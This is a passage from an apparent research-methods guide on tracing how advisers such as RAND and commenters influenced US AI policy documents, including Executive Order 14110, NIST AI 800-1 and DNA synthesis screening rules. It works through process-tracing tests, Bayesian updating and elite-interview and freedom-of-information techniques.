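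The Center for AI Policy gives a specific example of a change it had requested: the second draft has more detail on timelines across the life of an AI system. Whether this is good evidence of influence depends on how many other commenters asked for the same thing. With 70 submissions, the rarity score ln(*M*/*m*) would be ln 70 = 4.2 if only the center had asked, but ln 3.5 = 1.3 if 20 commenters had. A researcher would need to check the other submissions, including *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, by Schuett, Williams and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the one from the privacy group EPIC (2024).

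For biosecurity, the most important addition is an appendix that applies the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse. It partly fits a request from SIIA, a software industry association, which wanted NIST to provide technical guidance where it was available and to label other practices "aspirational". But SIIA's request was general, and NIST already had a reason to address biology. Executive Order 14110, which directed NIST to write the guidelines, mentions biological weapons in its definition of a dual-use model. NIST's Federal Register notice also lists the appendix separately from the "changes based on the previous round of public comment", which suggests that the appendix was NIST's own idea, although a commenter could still have proposed it.

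A second round of comments closed in March 2025. Submissions included one from the Center for AI Policy and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025). Researchers can test whether those comments had any effect only if NIST publishes another version of AI 800-1.

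## Process tracing

Executive Order 14110 had no docket, so researchers cannot study it the way they study agency rules. Critics nevertheless claim that the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that manages four research centres for the US government, helped to write the order and got what it wanted.

Process tracing suits claims like this one, about a single decision. The researcher lists the possible explanations for the outcome, works out what each implies about the steps leading up to it, and looks for evidence of those steps. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, insists that description comes first, because nobody can explain a change without "good snapshots at a series of specific moments". For the order, only the final version of the text is public. The record of what RAND's staff wanted is better, because two of them testified to the Senate in 2023.

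### Four explanations for one rule

Section 4.2 of the order requires companies to report to the government on AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. At least four explanations could account for this rule, and each would lead us to expect different events before the order came out.

| Explanation | Expected steps |
|---|---|
| RAND's advice changed the rule | White House drafts from before the advice lack the rule or set another threshold, and later drafts follow RAND |
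| The White House already held this view | Internal papers contain the rule before RAND gives any advice, and officials ask RAND only for detail |
| Former officials carried the idea | The idea appears in White House papers from when RAND's future staff worked there, and outlasts them |
| Many groups asked for the same thing | Several organisations send officials similar proposals, and officials would have acted without RAND's |

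The third explanation remains possible. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, and Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist there, had both worked in the White House, at OSTP and on the National Security Council. Matheny left in June 2022 after recruiting another adviser to work on AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). If such people had settled the policy while they were officials, they influenced the order but RAND did not. Their old jobs could also have helped RAND in 2023, since former officials know whom to contact, which would fit the first explanation.

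In a 2019 addendum, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. For example, officials might have decided on a reporting rule by themselves but taken the threshold from RAND. RAND would then have influenced the threshold but not the existence of the rule, so the researcher should trace the two separately.

Under all four explanations, the order would resemble RAND's recommendations, so the resemblance alone is not evidence of influence. The explanations differ on the sequence of events inside the White House, so the useful evidence would be about that sequence.

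### Straws, hoops and smoking guns

Process tracers often use four tests to assess evidence. Collier's version, which builds on work by Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett, classifies each test by whether passing it is necessary for an explanation to survive and whether passing it is sufficient to confirm the explanation. The examples in the last column apply the tests to the claim that RAND's advice changed the reporting rule.

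| Test | Necessary? | Sufficient? | Passing | Failing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | Slightly favours the explanation | Slightly weakens it | RAND's staff knew White House officials |
| Hoop | Yes | No | Keeps the explanation alive | Eliminates it | RAND advised officials before they settled the text |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | Confirms the explanation | Weakens it somewhat | An official's email says the threshold is new and comes from RAND's memo |
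| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | Confirms it and eliminates its rivals | Eliminates it | A complete drafting file gives the reason for every change |

The last two examples differ in how complete the records are. An email that credits RAND would be strong evidence of influence, but its absence would mean little, because officials do not write down every reason. If a file did record the reason for every change, the lack of any reference to RAND would refute the claim. Doubly decisive tests are rare because few files are that complete.

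Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly, since the same evidence can count as a different test if the explanation or the researcher's background knowledge changes. Evidence that RAND sent the White House a draft would come close to confirming that RAND took part in the drafting. It would be only straw-in-the-wind evidence that the order would have been different without RAND's involvement.

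### What people have said about RAND's part

Most of the public evidence comes from a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Senator Ted Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, sent it to Matheny on 13 September 2024. Cruz argued that the order was part of a campaign to restrict speech, and he had an obvious interest in making RAND's role look large. His account relies heavily on a December 2023 Politico report.

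Cruz writes that, days before the president signed the order, Matheny "openly admitted" that RAND had helped the White House draft it. The timing makes this more credible than a later boast, because Matheny was not taking credit for a published text that happened to suit RAND. But Cruz does not quote the remark, and "helped" could mean anything from making a phone call to supplying a finished section.

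According to Cruz, Politico reported that a senior information scientist and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. That section covers AI safety and security, including the reporting rule and the clause on DNA screening.

RAND described a smaller role. According to Cruz, a spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025, Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* included another statement, which said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order but that RAND's researchers had supplied "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it. That statement is compatible with Matheny's remark if he was speaking about his staff's work.

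RAND's "initial" role may still have been important. Early advice can matter more than late advice because officials have committed themselves to less. At that stage, a few pages of recommendations could have determined what section 4 covered. Even a long draft might have changed only the phrasing if it was written after those decisions.

Cruz's last and most easily checked piece of evidence is that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations a senior RAND official gave Congress. The official, Alstott, testified on 19 September 2023, 41 days before the order.

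### Six recommendations against the order

In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) recommended four actions on AI and two on gene synthesis. The table compares them with sections 4.1 to 4.4 of the White House text.

| Alstott's recommendation | Executive Order 14110 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Make owners of large computing clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips) report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Owners report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second; customer checks cover only foreign customers of cloud companies | Partial |
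| Make developers protect powerful models from theft, perhaps from 10²⁶ operations upwards | Developers report what protection they have, from 10²⁶ operations upwards | Partial, with the same number |
| Have independent assessors review powerful models, and hold back unsafe ones | Developers report the results of safety tests; nobody gains a power to stop a release | Weak |
| Create a safe harbour where companies and government can share safety problems | No safe harbour | None |
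| Require sellers of synthetic DNA, including cloud laboratories and makers of benchtop machines, to verify their customers | Customer screening goes into a framework that federally funded buyers' suppliers must follow | Partial |
| Require screening above a set length (for example, 50 base pairs), with a universal, continuously updated mechanism | Sequence screening goes into the same framework, with continuing identification of dangerous sequences but no length | Partial |

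The order covers five of Alstott's six subjects but adopts none of his recommendations in full. Cruz's statement is therefore too strong, unless "captures" means only that the order deals with a similar subject. In most of the differences on AI, Alstott wanted the government to impose safeguards, while the order mostly asked companies to report on the ones they had.

Even the rule on computing clusters sets a much higher threshold than Alstott's example, though the two look similar. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, performs very roughly 1 to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precisions common in training. A cluster would need about 50,000 to 100,000 of these chips to reach the rule's threshold of 10²⁰, at least five times as many as in Alstott's example.

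None of this rules out RAND's influence. An adviser who asks for a licensing system and gets a reporting rule can still have influenced the policy. RAND's private drafts may also have been more modest than Alstott's testimony, which he gave in his own name. But "all six" is not evidence of unusually close agreement.

The most specific match is 10²⁶. Alstott suggested it as a threshold for his security requirement and described it as several times larger than any previous AI system. The order uses it as a threshold for reporting. Two groups working separately could easily have picked this number, because anyone who wanted a power of ten just above the existing models would have chosen it. Alternatively, if RAND was advising the White House that autumn, Alstott may have learned from officials which threshold they had in mind.

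In March 2023, RAND's president told the Senate that the government should consider tracking high-performance computing hardware and what people use it for (Matheny, 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). He had therefore publicly raised the general idea behind the cluster rule more than seven months before the order. This shows that RAND did not simply adopt the idea after seeing the order, but it doesn't show where officials got it.

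### How far the evidence goes

The next table classifies each piece by what it contributes to the claim that RAND's advice changed at least one provision.

| Evidence | Test | Can it separate RAND's influence from the rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND confirms that its researchers advised policymakers | Hoop, passed | No. Officials could have asked for advice after deciding |
| Politico reports "substantial" drafts | Straw in the wind | Hardly, without the drafts and their dates |
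| RAND describes "initial recommendations" | Straw in the wind | Slightly, since early advice is likelier to matter |
| The order covers five of Alstott's six subjects | Straw in the wind | No. All four explanations predict an overlap |
| Alstott and the order both use 10²⁶ | Straw in the wind, though a firmer one | Slightly, unless officials or a third party had the number first |
| Alstott and Matheny had worked in the White House | Straw in the wind | No. It fits the former-officials explanation at least as well |

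RAND passes the hoop test on its own evidence, which is better than Cruz's because an organisation under attack for its involvement had no reason to invent it. Nothing on the list is a smoking gun, which would be something like a White House draft that predates RAND's advice and sets a different threshold, followed by an official's note adopting RAND's threshold.

The rival explanations also need testing. The explanation that officials had already made up their minds passes a hoop test only if they decided before RAND's advice arrived. RAND's statement that policymakers approached it is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it, because officials also ask for help when they are undecided. Supporting the explanation that many groups asked for the same thing would require dated proposals from other organisations, and for the 10²⁶ rule those proposals would have to contain a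 similar threshold.

### The Bayesian version

The four tests treat evidence as something an explanation passes or fails. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, prefer to ask how much each piece should change a researcher's confidence. They use Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, in its odds form:

P(*H*₁ | *E*, *I*) / P(*H*₂ | *E*, *I*) = [P(*H*₁ | *I*) / P(*H*₂ | *I*)] × [P(*E* | *H*₁, *I*) / P(*E* | *H*₂, *I*)]

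*H*₁ and *H*₂ are two rival explanations, *E* is the evidence and *I* is everything the researcher knew beforehand. The first bracket holds the odds before the researcher sees the evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if *H*₁ is true divided by its probability if *H*₂ is true. To estimate these probabilities, the researcher imagines one world in which *H*₁ is true and another in which *H*₂ is true, and asks how surprising the evidence would be in each.

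Fairfield and Charman convert the likelihood ratio to decibels, 10 × log₁₀(ratio), because they think people judge degrees of confidence better on a scale they know from sound. Evidence that is ten times as likely under one explanation as under the other is worth 10 decibels. They suggest treating about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, as decisive.

The four tests then become extreme cases. A hoop test is evidence that is almost certain under the explanation, so its absence is very damaging. A smoking gun is evidence that is almost impossible under the rival explanations. Bennett illustrated a smoking gun with evidence that had a probability of 0.2 under one explanation and 0.05 under the alternative. The ratio is 4, or 6 decibels, which Fairfield and Charman consider far too weak to count as a smoking gun. Failing to find that evidence would multiply the odds of the first explanation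 by 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84, so its absence would barely matter.

Humphreys and Jacobs (2023), in *Bayesian Answers*, apply the same updating both to correlations across many cases and to clues from a single case. Their earlier model sorts cases by what would have happened with and without the supposed cause. RAND did give advice and the reporting rule did appear, so only two of its four types are possible. In a "beneficial" case the advice produced the rule (the word implies no approval), and in a "destined" case the rule would have appeared anyway. If *K* is a clue from inside the process, and RAND was as likely to give advice in either type of case, then:

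P(beneficial | *K*) = P(*K* | beneficial) × *b* / [P(*K* | beneficial) × *b* + P(*K* | destined) × *d*]

Here *b* and *d* are the starting probabilities of the two types. This is very close to the counterfactual definition of influence. Fairfield and Charman find the model cumbersome for explaining a single case, because the types do not show how the cause worked. "Destined", for example, covers both a White House that had already decided and one that would have listened to somebody else.

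### A worked update

The numbers in this example are illustrative. They show how the calculation works and are not estimates of RAND's influence.

The question is why the reporting threshold is 10²⁶. To simplify the arithmetic, the example combines two explanations, so "officials had decided" includes decisions that former officials had shaped. The three remaining explanations start with equal probabilities. The first piece of evidence is that RAND's spokespeople said its researchers had advised policymakers. The second is that Alstott also gave the Senate the figure of 10²⁶.

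| | RAND's advice set the number | Officials had already decided | Other groups' requests would have been enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of RAND's statement | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability of Alstott's number, given RAND's statement | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| The two multiplied | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Updated probability | 0.54/0.96 = 0.56 | 0.18/0.96 = 0.19 | 0.24/0.96 = 0.25 |

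RAND's influence has become the likeliest explanation, but its odds against a prior White House decision are only 3 to 1, or 4.8 decibels.

The table records what people said as the evidence. Fairfield and Charman recommend recording evidence this way because a source's reliability can depend on which explanation is true. For example, a RAND spokesperson would have more involvement to play down if RAND had written half of section 4 than if it had answered two technical questions.

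The words "given RAND's statement" matter too. Suppose officials had already chosen the number. If RAND had no contact with them, Alstott's using the same number would be a coincidence, with a probability of perhaps 0.1. Once the researcher knows that RAND was advising the officials, the probability rises to 0.3, because Alstott could have heard the number from them. Using 0.1 by mistake would turn odds of 3 to 1 into 9 to 1. Taking earlier evidence into account in this way also prevents double counting. Cruz and Fox News both cite Politico's report, so once the researcher has counted the report, their repeating it adds almost no evidence.

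A White House draft that already contained 10²⁶ and predated any advice from RAND would outweigh all the public evidence. Let the probability of finding such a draft be 0.001 if RAND set the number (allowing for a misdated file), 0.2 if officials had already decided, and 0.1 if other groups' requests were enough. Finding one would then lower the probability that RAND set the number from 56% to under 1%.

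### Objections to the method

The probabilities are subjective. The RAND record doesn't determine whether a likelihood should be 0.3 or 0.15, and people also start with different prior probabilities. Someone who began with a 10% probability that RAND set the number, and split the rest equally among the other explanations, would end at 22% after the two statements, while someone who began at 60% would end at 79%.

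Fairfield and Charman accept that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves a good deal of arbitrariness. They recommend repeating the calculation with different starting points, or publishing only the likelihood ratios and letting readers supply their own starting points. If the evidence is strong, the starting point stops mattering. With the imaginary early draft, both people would end below 3%, so their disagreement over the real evidence shows how weak that evidence is.

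Omitting a rival explanation is a more serious problem. The updated probabilities add up to 100% only because the researcher assumes the list of explanations is complete. Suppose a fourth explanation, that an AI company privately proposed 10²⁶, fitted the two statements as well as the explanation about other groups' requests does. Adding it, and giving all four explanations equal starting probabilities, would cut the probability of the RAND explanation from 56% to 45% without any new evidence.

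Some researchers try to avoid omitting a rival explanation by comparing their own with its negation, such as "RAND did not set the number". Fairfield and Charman object that nobody can judge how likely the evidence would be under such a vague alternative. In their example, a suspect's glove would be quite likely to turn up at a murder scene if a bitter former spouse had framed the suspect, but unlikely if a stranger had committed the murder. The researcher therefore has to name each alternative and redo the comparison whenever a new one turns up. Naming the alternatives makes it easier for others to notice that one is missing, but it does not supply the missing explanation.

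The evidence may also be selective, because Politico and Cruz were investigating RAND. If a university group or a DNA supplier had also sent the White House drafts, the public record could look just as it does now. The researcher can reduce this bias by searching equally hard for evidence about each possible adviser and by asking how likely each piece of evidence was to become public. Nobody has published a comparable investigation of the other possible advisers, so the lack of evidence about them is only weak evidence that they had no influence.

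Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, concludes that Bayesian process tracing, as it then stood, in many respects introduced more bias than it corrected. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, view the method much more favourably and attribute doubts about it partly to misunderstandings, including about when explanations exclude each other. They also point out that Bayes' rule holds universally because it only rearranges the basic rule for multiplying probabilities, but this does not justify the numbers people put into it. For a case as thinly documented as RAND's, a published figure of 56% would be misleading. The calculation is more useful for identifying which likelihood two people disagree about.

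### Who wrote the synthesis-screening clause?

Section 4.4(b), the clause on DNA screening, needs its own analysis, because evidence that RAND influenced the reporting rule for AI models would not show that it influenced this clause. Politico's report about section 4 does not show this either. That section also covers infrastructure, cyber defence and the labelling of AI-generated content, so RAND staff could have drafted pages of it without working on DNA screening.

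Two of Alstott's six recommendations concern gene synthesis, so the clause broadly fits what he wanted, but the details fit less well. He asked for customer checks and sequence screening as general requirements, while the order imposed them through research grants. His testimony does not mention research grants or three other elements of the clause: supplier attestations, NIST technical standards and stress tests by the Department of Homeland Security. The clause also omits his most distinctive details, the 50-base-pair threshold and the coverage of cloud laboratories.

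His testimony also has no counterpart to the order's other biological number, the reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That threshold is a thousandth of the general one.

Rival explanations are also much stronger here, because officials could have found the idea in many places other than RAND. Calls for mandatory screening long predated the order. As CSET notes, these calls covered checks on both sequences and customers, so they included both of Alstott's recommendations in outline. The clause also requires OSTP to incorporate "existing United States Government guidance" where appropriate, and HHS had already issued some.

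Officials may have needed a reason to put synthesis screening in an order about AI. CSET's analysts thought readers might be surprised to find DNA synthesis there. Alstott had made the connection publicly six weeks earlier, telling senators that AI was lowering the barriers to biological attacks while gene synthesis was becoming cheaper and more widespread. Matheny's list from March had asked for more investment in biosecurity because of AI, but didn't mention synthesis screening. According to RAND, he also briefed the House intelligence committee on synthetic biology and AI that year. So RAND might have influenced the agenda, by helping to get screening into the order, even if it contributed none of the clause's wording. The evidence for this is a straw in the wind, because other biosecurity specialists or the officials themselves could have made the same connection.

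The 50-base-pair figure deserves separate attention because OSTP's 2024 framework set its second-stage window at 50 nucleotides. To credit RAND with that number, a researcher would first need to check whether HHS's drafts or other groups' proposals included it before Alstott's testimony.

None of these documents names the author of section 4.4(b). Cruz attributes work on section 4 to RAND without singling out the biological provisions, and RAND's statements do not identify the provisions its staff worked on. CSET explains which agencies must carry out the clause but not who drafted it. These documents support the conclusion that RAND advised on the order and wanted synthesis screening, but they do not establish whether its advice caused any part of the clause.

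Cruz asked for records that could help narrow this down. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024) lists his requests, which included every meeting between RAND and federal employees from 1 June to 1 November 2023, and all documents and research RAND had given the government since January 2021. A RAND draft of section 4.4(b) from that summer would be important evidence, especially if it contained the funding condition. To learn whether officials had already decided on the clause by then, a researcher would also need the officials' own drafts or the recollections of someone who worked on them.

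## Elite interviews

An elite interview is a research interview with someone who took part in a decision or had direct knowledge of it. "Elite" refers to the person's place in the process, not their rank or fame, so a junior agency lawyer who rewrote a definition qualifies. If the White House never releases its drafts of section 4.4(b), the people who worked on them may be the only source on how the clause came about.

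### What only participants can report

Much of the advice that drafters get never enters a docket. On Dean Ball's last day at OSTP, where he had led the drafting of the AI Action Plan, two legal scholars interviewed him for *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law and policy (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). He said that strangers, professional contacts and several schoolmates he had not spoken to for almost 20 years had all got in touch. He also described having as little as 20 minutes to think through a complicated question. A decision made that quickly may leave no written record of the reasons for it.

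Participants can also describe unpublished drafts and explain why they preferred one option to another. Comparing two versions of a policy might show that officials changed a screening window from 30 nucleotides to 50, but not whether they did so because of false alarms, cost or one colleague's insistence. Interviews matter most for provisions that someone kept out of the final text. In the hypothetical case of the deleted central log for benchtop machines, an official who mentions the log gives the researcher a subject and a date for a records request.

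Interviews are less useful for establishing the counterfactual, because an official can remember what the draft said before a supplier called but can only guess what it would have said without the call. The researcher should therefore ask mainly about the earlier draft and treat the guess as an opinion.

### Choosing whom to interview

The political scientist Oisín Tansey argued in 2007 that random sampling is the wrong approach for process tracing, where the aim is to find out what happened in one case. A random sample can leave out the people who know what happened. Surveys usually rely on random samples so that researchers can generalise to a larger population.

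Suppose that 40 people had some contact with a draft, but only three were present when officials settled the definition of a sequence of concern. The probability that a random sample of ten would miss all three is

(30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38) ≈ 0.41

and the sample would include all three only about 1% of the time. Tansey recommends choosing people by the positions they held and by their reputation among other participants, then asking them who else was involved.

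To study the definition that OSTP narrowed in 2024, a researcher would want to interview whoever kept the master draft, the committee members who could block a change, and the technical staff who advised them. The researcher should also interview outsiders who wanted the narrow definition and outsiders who wanted the broad one. Referrals alone are not enough to find all these people, because interviewees tend to recommend colleagues who agree with them. It helps to ask each interviewee who argued against the change.

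Interviewees who lost a policy dispute are especially useful. A biosecurity specialist who wanted to keep the April definition has no success to exaggerate and may remember very well what defeated it. Losers can be biased too, since it is more comfortable to blame an opponent's lobbying than a weak argument. But if a winner and a loser both describe the same meeting as the turning point, the researcher has a much better lead than either account would provide alone.

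The study should report how many people the researcher approached in each role and how many agreed, refused or did not reply. If six of seven specialists agree to talk and all five suppliers decline, the interviews will give only the specialists' side, however carefully they were conducted.

Each interview should cover one provision and a short period. The question "What did the definition say in early June 2024, and what did it say when you next saw it?" prompts a memory that the researcher can check, whereas "How influential were DNA suppliers?" invites a general opinion. The interviewer should first ask for an unaided account, then show the April and September versions side by side and ask again. Documents help people remember, but they can also suggest memories, so the notes should record which details the interviewee gave before seeing the text.

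### Experts on AI companies' influence

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked a much broader question in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*: how companies try to influence American policy on general-purpose AI, and what regulatory capture would look like there. Kevin Wei conducted 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. One was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part.

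| Interviewees' background | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Congress (one current and one former staffer) | 2 |
| Universities and research organisations | 5 |
| US think tanks, an advocacy group and a foundation | 6 |
| EU think tanks | 3 |
| UK think tank | 1 |

The team found interviewees through lists of experts, web searches and referrals, and sought a range of political views. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and they listed nobody as a White House or agency official. Most of the interviews therefore record informed observers' judgements. In Dür's terms, this is a study of attributed influence, and few interviewees would count as elite interviewees for any given provision.

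Experts identified agenda-setting as an important channel in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academics in 10, and control over what information officials see in 9. These counts measure how many interviews experts raised each channel in, not how much it changed policy. Wei had shown the interviewees a table of possible channels, which makes their answers easier to compare but may have prompted some to mention channels they would not otherwise have thought of.

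Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy. A majority worried that companies would secure weak rules or none at all, while only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors. Only one mentioned that industry might overwhelm officials with information. That fits Tran and colleagues' later finding that businesses cite less evidence in their comments than most other groups do.

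The former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have more data than their critics. Another interviewee, a policy executive at a European think tank, thought that the period before a legislative proposal exists might matter most, because it determines what the draft looks like. If both are right, a researcher tracing a screening window should try especially hard to interview whoever proposed the first number.

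RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center conducted the study. The study covers only corporate influence, so it provides no evidence for or against claims about non-profits that advise the government on their own behalf, including RAND.

### Former regulators on useful comments

A survey can reach more of the officials who receive advice than interviews can. Tran and colleagues describe a survey of 115 former regulators from the Environmental Protection Agency, published in 2024 by Rachel Topazian, Emma McGinty and Shelley Hearne. The respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

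This suggests what kind of submission to look for, such as a DNA supplier's figures on false alarms, but it does not show which submissions changed a rule. Regulators also have a reason to give this answer, since few would want to say in a survey that they listened more to well-connected companies. And officials can value a comment without acting on it. Ball said that the White House turned down "a lot of great ideas" from the public responses on the Action Plan, for brevity and focus.

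### How testimony goes wrong

Lobbyists and advocates have an incentive to claim credit, and their claims may be exaggerated even when they have some basis in fact. For example, the Johns Hopkins centre recommended the Action Plan's funding condition, but the requirement dates from 2023, so a staff member who told an interviewer "we got that into the plan" would be overstating the centre's influence.

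Officials often have the opposite incentive, to understate outside influence. Ball said White House staff represent the president, not themselves, and have to carry out the president's vision. Someone who sees the job that way may find it awkward to admit that a company wrote a paragraph of the policy. For example, a drafter might paste a supplier's definition into a framework after a phone call, then say a year later that "the committee developed it", which is true only in the sense that the committee discussed and approved it.

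Memories can change to fit later events. An official who worked on the April 2024 framework might now sincerely remember worrying that AI-designed proteins could evade screening, although Microsoft and its partners did not demonstrate this until October 2025. A dated record can sometimes show whether a memory is accurate. When Rozenshtein suggested that working in the White House had changed Ball's mind about a moratorium on state AI laws, Ball replied that he had argued against the idea in two press interviews the previous December. One of those interviews was published, so a researcher can check his account. Most drafters have no such record of what they thought at the time, although their emails may help.

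Readers cannot check what unnamed sources say. For example, an executive at a US think tank told Wei and colleagues about "dinners where gifting limits were stretched to their broadest definition", but readers cannot find out who gave the dinners, which officials attended, or whether any policy changed afterwards.

Several interviewees may also repeat the same story. Two experts independently brought up Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act. Bloomberg had reported on his lobbying in 2023, before the interviews, so both experts may have relied on the same article. In a small field such as DNA screening, where many participants know each other, every interviewee may have heard the same story before the interviews.

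### Weighing what people say

The likelihood ratios used in Bayesian process tracing help explain why some testimony deserves more weight. Suppose the claim is that a DNA supplier persuaded OSTP to narrow its definition in 2024. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Testimony | Probability if the supplier persuaded OSTP | Probability if it did not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's lobbyist says it did | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
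| An official who had favoured the broad definition says it did | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 |
| A second official, who heard this from the first, repeats it | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

The lobbyist's statement is weak evidence because the lobbyist would probably make it even if it were false. The first official's statement is ten times as strong because it goes against the official's own interest. Few officials would volunteer that a company had talked them out of their position unless it had. The second official's statement adds nothing because it only repeats a colleague's story, and officials would repeat such a story whether or not it was true.

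If the second official had instead been on the call with the supplier and had separately given the same account, that statement might also have a ratio of 15. The two statements together would have a ratio of 225, or about 23.5 decibels, which would be strong evidence but short of the 30 decibels that Fairfield and Charman treat as decisive.

The researcher needs to ask how each person knows what happened. An official who took a supplier's call and a lawyer who received a rewritten definition the next morning learned what happened independently, but two people who heard about the call at the same conference share a source, even if they work for different organisations and have never met.

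A speaker's interests change, so it can be hard to tell whether a remark goes against them. If biosecurity specialists later attacked the narrower definition, an official might be glad to blame a supplier for it. The researcher should consider what the speaker stood to gain at the time of the interview. By that standard, one of Ball's more credible remarks is that he wished the Action Plan had been more specific about the electricity grid, because he had led the drafting and was otherwise very positive about the plan.

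Statements made before the outcome was known also deserve extra weight, such as the remark by RAND's president days before the 2023 order. So do details that would be easy to disprove if false. A researcher can check several details in "They rang on the Tuesday before the committee met, and I changed the second sentence that evening", but none in "industry was very involved".

### Named or anonymous

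Wei and colleagues kept their interviews anonymous so that people could speak in more depth about the policy process, since most information about industry influence is not public. Ball's interview shows how much a named source may hold back. He would repeat what he had said in White House discussions but not what others had said, and he would not describe internal deliberations about overriding state AI laws. Serving officials risk even more by being named, and a supplier's employee may need to work with the same agency again.

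The main objection to anonymity is that it hides what readers need to judge the testimony, including the speaker's interests and how the speaker knows what they claim. It also lets people exaggerate or settle scores without risk to their reputations, and anyone they accuse will find it hard to reply. These problems can become permanent if researchers delete all their identifiable data, as Wei and colleagues did. Deletion protects the interviewees, but it also prevents later researchers from going back to them with a document that contradicts what they said.

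Anonymity is also hardest to provide where it would be most useful. Ball said that the first draft of the Action Plan existed on only a few people's computers. Calling a source "an official who worked on the first draft" might therefore identify them to colleagues, while "a government official" would give readers almost no information.

For a single provision, a reasonable compromise is to withhold the interviewee's name but publish how they know what they report, for example "a participant who read both versions before September 2024". The researcher can also ask to quote particular sentences by name, and can deposit the full transcript in an archive that will keep it closed for an agreed period. Even then, one anonymous statement is better used as a lead to documents and other witnesses than as the sole basis for an attribution.

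### Dean Ball on the AI Action Plan

OSTP published no draft of the Action Plan, so Ball's description of the drafting is valuable. He told Frazier and colleagues that the first draft was complete by late April or early May 2025. From then until the plan came out on 23 July, agencies and White House offices went through every objective and action. They made some items more specific, corrected others on technical grounds, scaled some to fit the available staff and money, and debated whether to include others at all. Ball combined everyone's edits from separate Word files. He found this stage much harder than writing the first draft, partly because every agency wanted a mention in every item.

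Outsiders therefore had at least two ways to influence the plan. They could persuade the few people who wrote the first draft, or they could persuade an agency to ask for a change later. A study that looked only at contacts with OSTP would miss the second route.

Ball did not discuss who wrote the plan's DNA screening provision, why it rejects voluntary attestation, or where the recommendation on sharing customer data came from, and his interviewers did not ask. He mentioned biological risk only in passing, once in connection with companies' safety disclosures and once while criticising the Biden administration's approach to AI.

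Ball's dates are still useful. The Johns Hopkins centre sent its submission in mid-March, early enough to reach the people writing the first draft. ARI published its criticism of self-attestation on 9 July, about two months after that draft was complete but while edits could still have been under way. If the first draft already rejected attestation, ARI's document cannot have been the cause, although earlier private advice from ARI could have been. If an agency added the phrase rejecting attestation in mid-July, ARI's document could have been the cause. The May order on biological research came out at about the time the first draft was finished, so wording or ideas could have passed in either direction. Asking Ball whether the first draft contained the phrase on attestation could eliminate one of these explanations.

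His testimony has limits even on the subjects he covered. He left OSTP in August after about four months, so he could not have witnessed White House discussions much before April. He was describing his own work shortly before joining a think tank, and he said that everything he had deeply cared about and pushed for made it into the plan. The published transcript is machine-generated and contains errors, so a researcher should check the recording before relying on his exact words.

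### Questions for tracing one provision

These questions about the definition of a sequence of concern are for someone who took part in OSTP's revision of its 2024 framework. The interviewer does not name any stakeholder until the interviewee does, and does not show the two versions until question 5. Publishing the questions with the results, as Wei and colleagues did in their preprint, lets readers judge whether any were leading.

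1. What was your job between April and September 2024, and which versions of the framework did you read or edit at the time?
2. What definitions did people consider before the April version came out?
3. When did you first hear that the definition might change, and from whom?
4. What reasons did people give for and against the change, and who gave them?
5. Here are the April and September definitions. Do they change or add to anything you have told me?
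6. Did you see any versions in between? What did they say, and who might have copies?
7. Who had the final say, what had they favoured in April, and when did they change their minds?
8. Which people outside government discussed the definition with you or your colleagues, and when? Had anyone in government asked them to?
9. What did they tell you that you did not already know?
10. What do you think the definition would say if those conversations had not taken place?
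11. Which other changes to the definition did you consider and reject, and why?
12. Which of these events did you witness, which did you read about at the time, and which did you hear about from someone else?
13. Who was unhappy with the result, and who would give a different account of how it came about?

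## Freedom-of-information records

Freedom-of-information laws give the public a right to request government documents. Officials wrote most of these documents while they were still deciding what a policy should say, so researchers can use them to establish when things happened, even if an interviewee has forgotten or would rather not say. But the laws also let governments withhold a great deal, and they protect officials' internal discussions much more than messages from outsiders.

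### What a file can show

For a single provision, the most useful records are successive dated drafts. If one draft predates a stakeholder's request and the next follows it, the researcher can see what the provision said before the stakeholder acted. Tracked changes also show who made each edit. An email may show the exact wording a stakeholder proposed, when it arrived and who received it. Calendars show only that a stakeholder had access to officials, but they help a researcher decide which days' emails to request.

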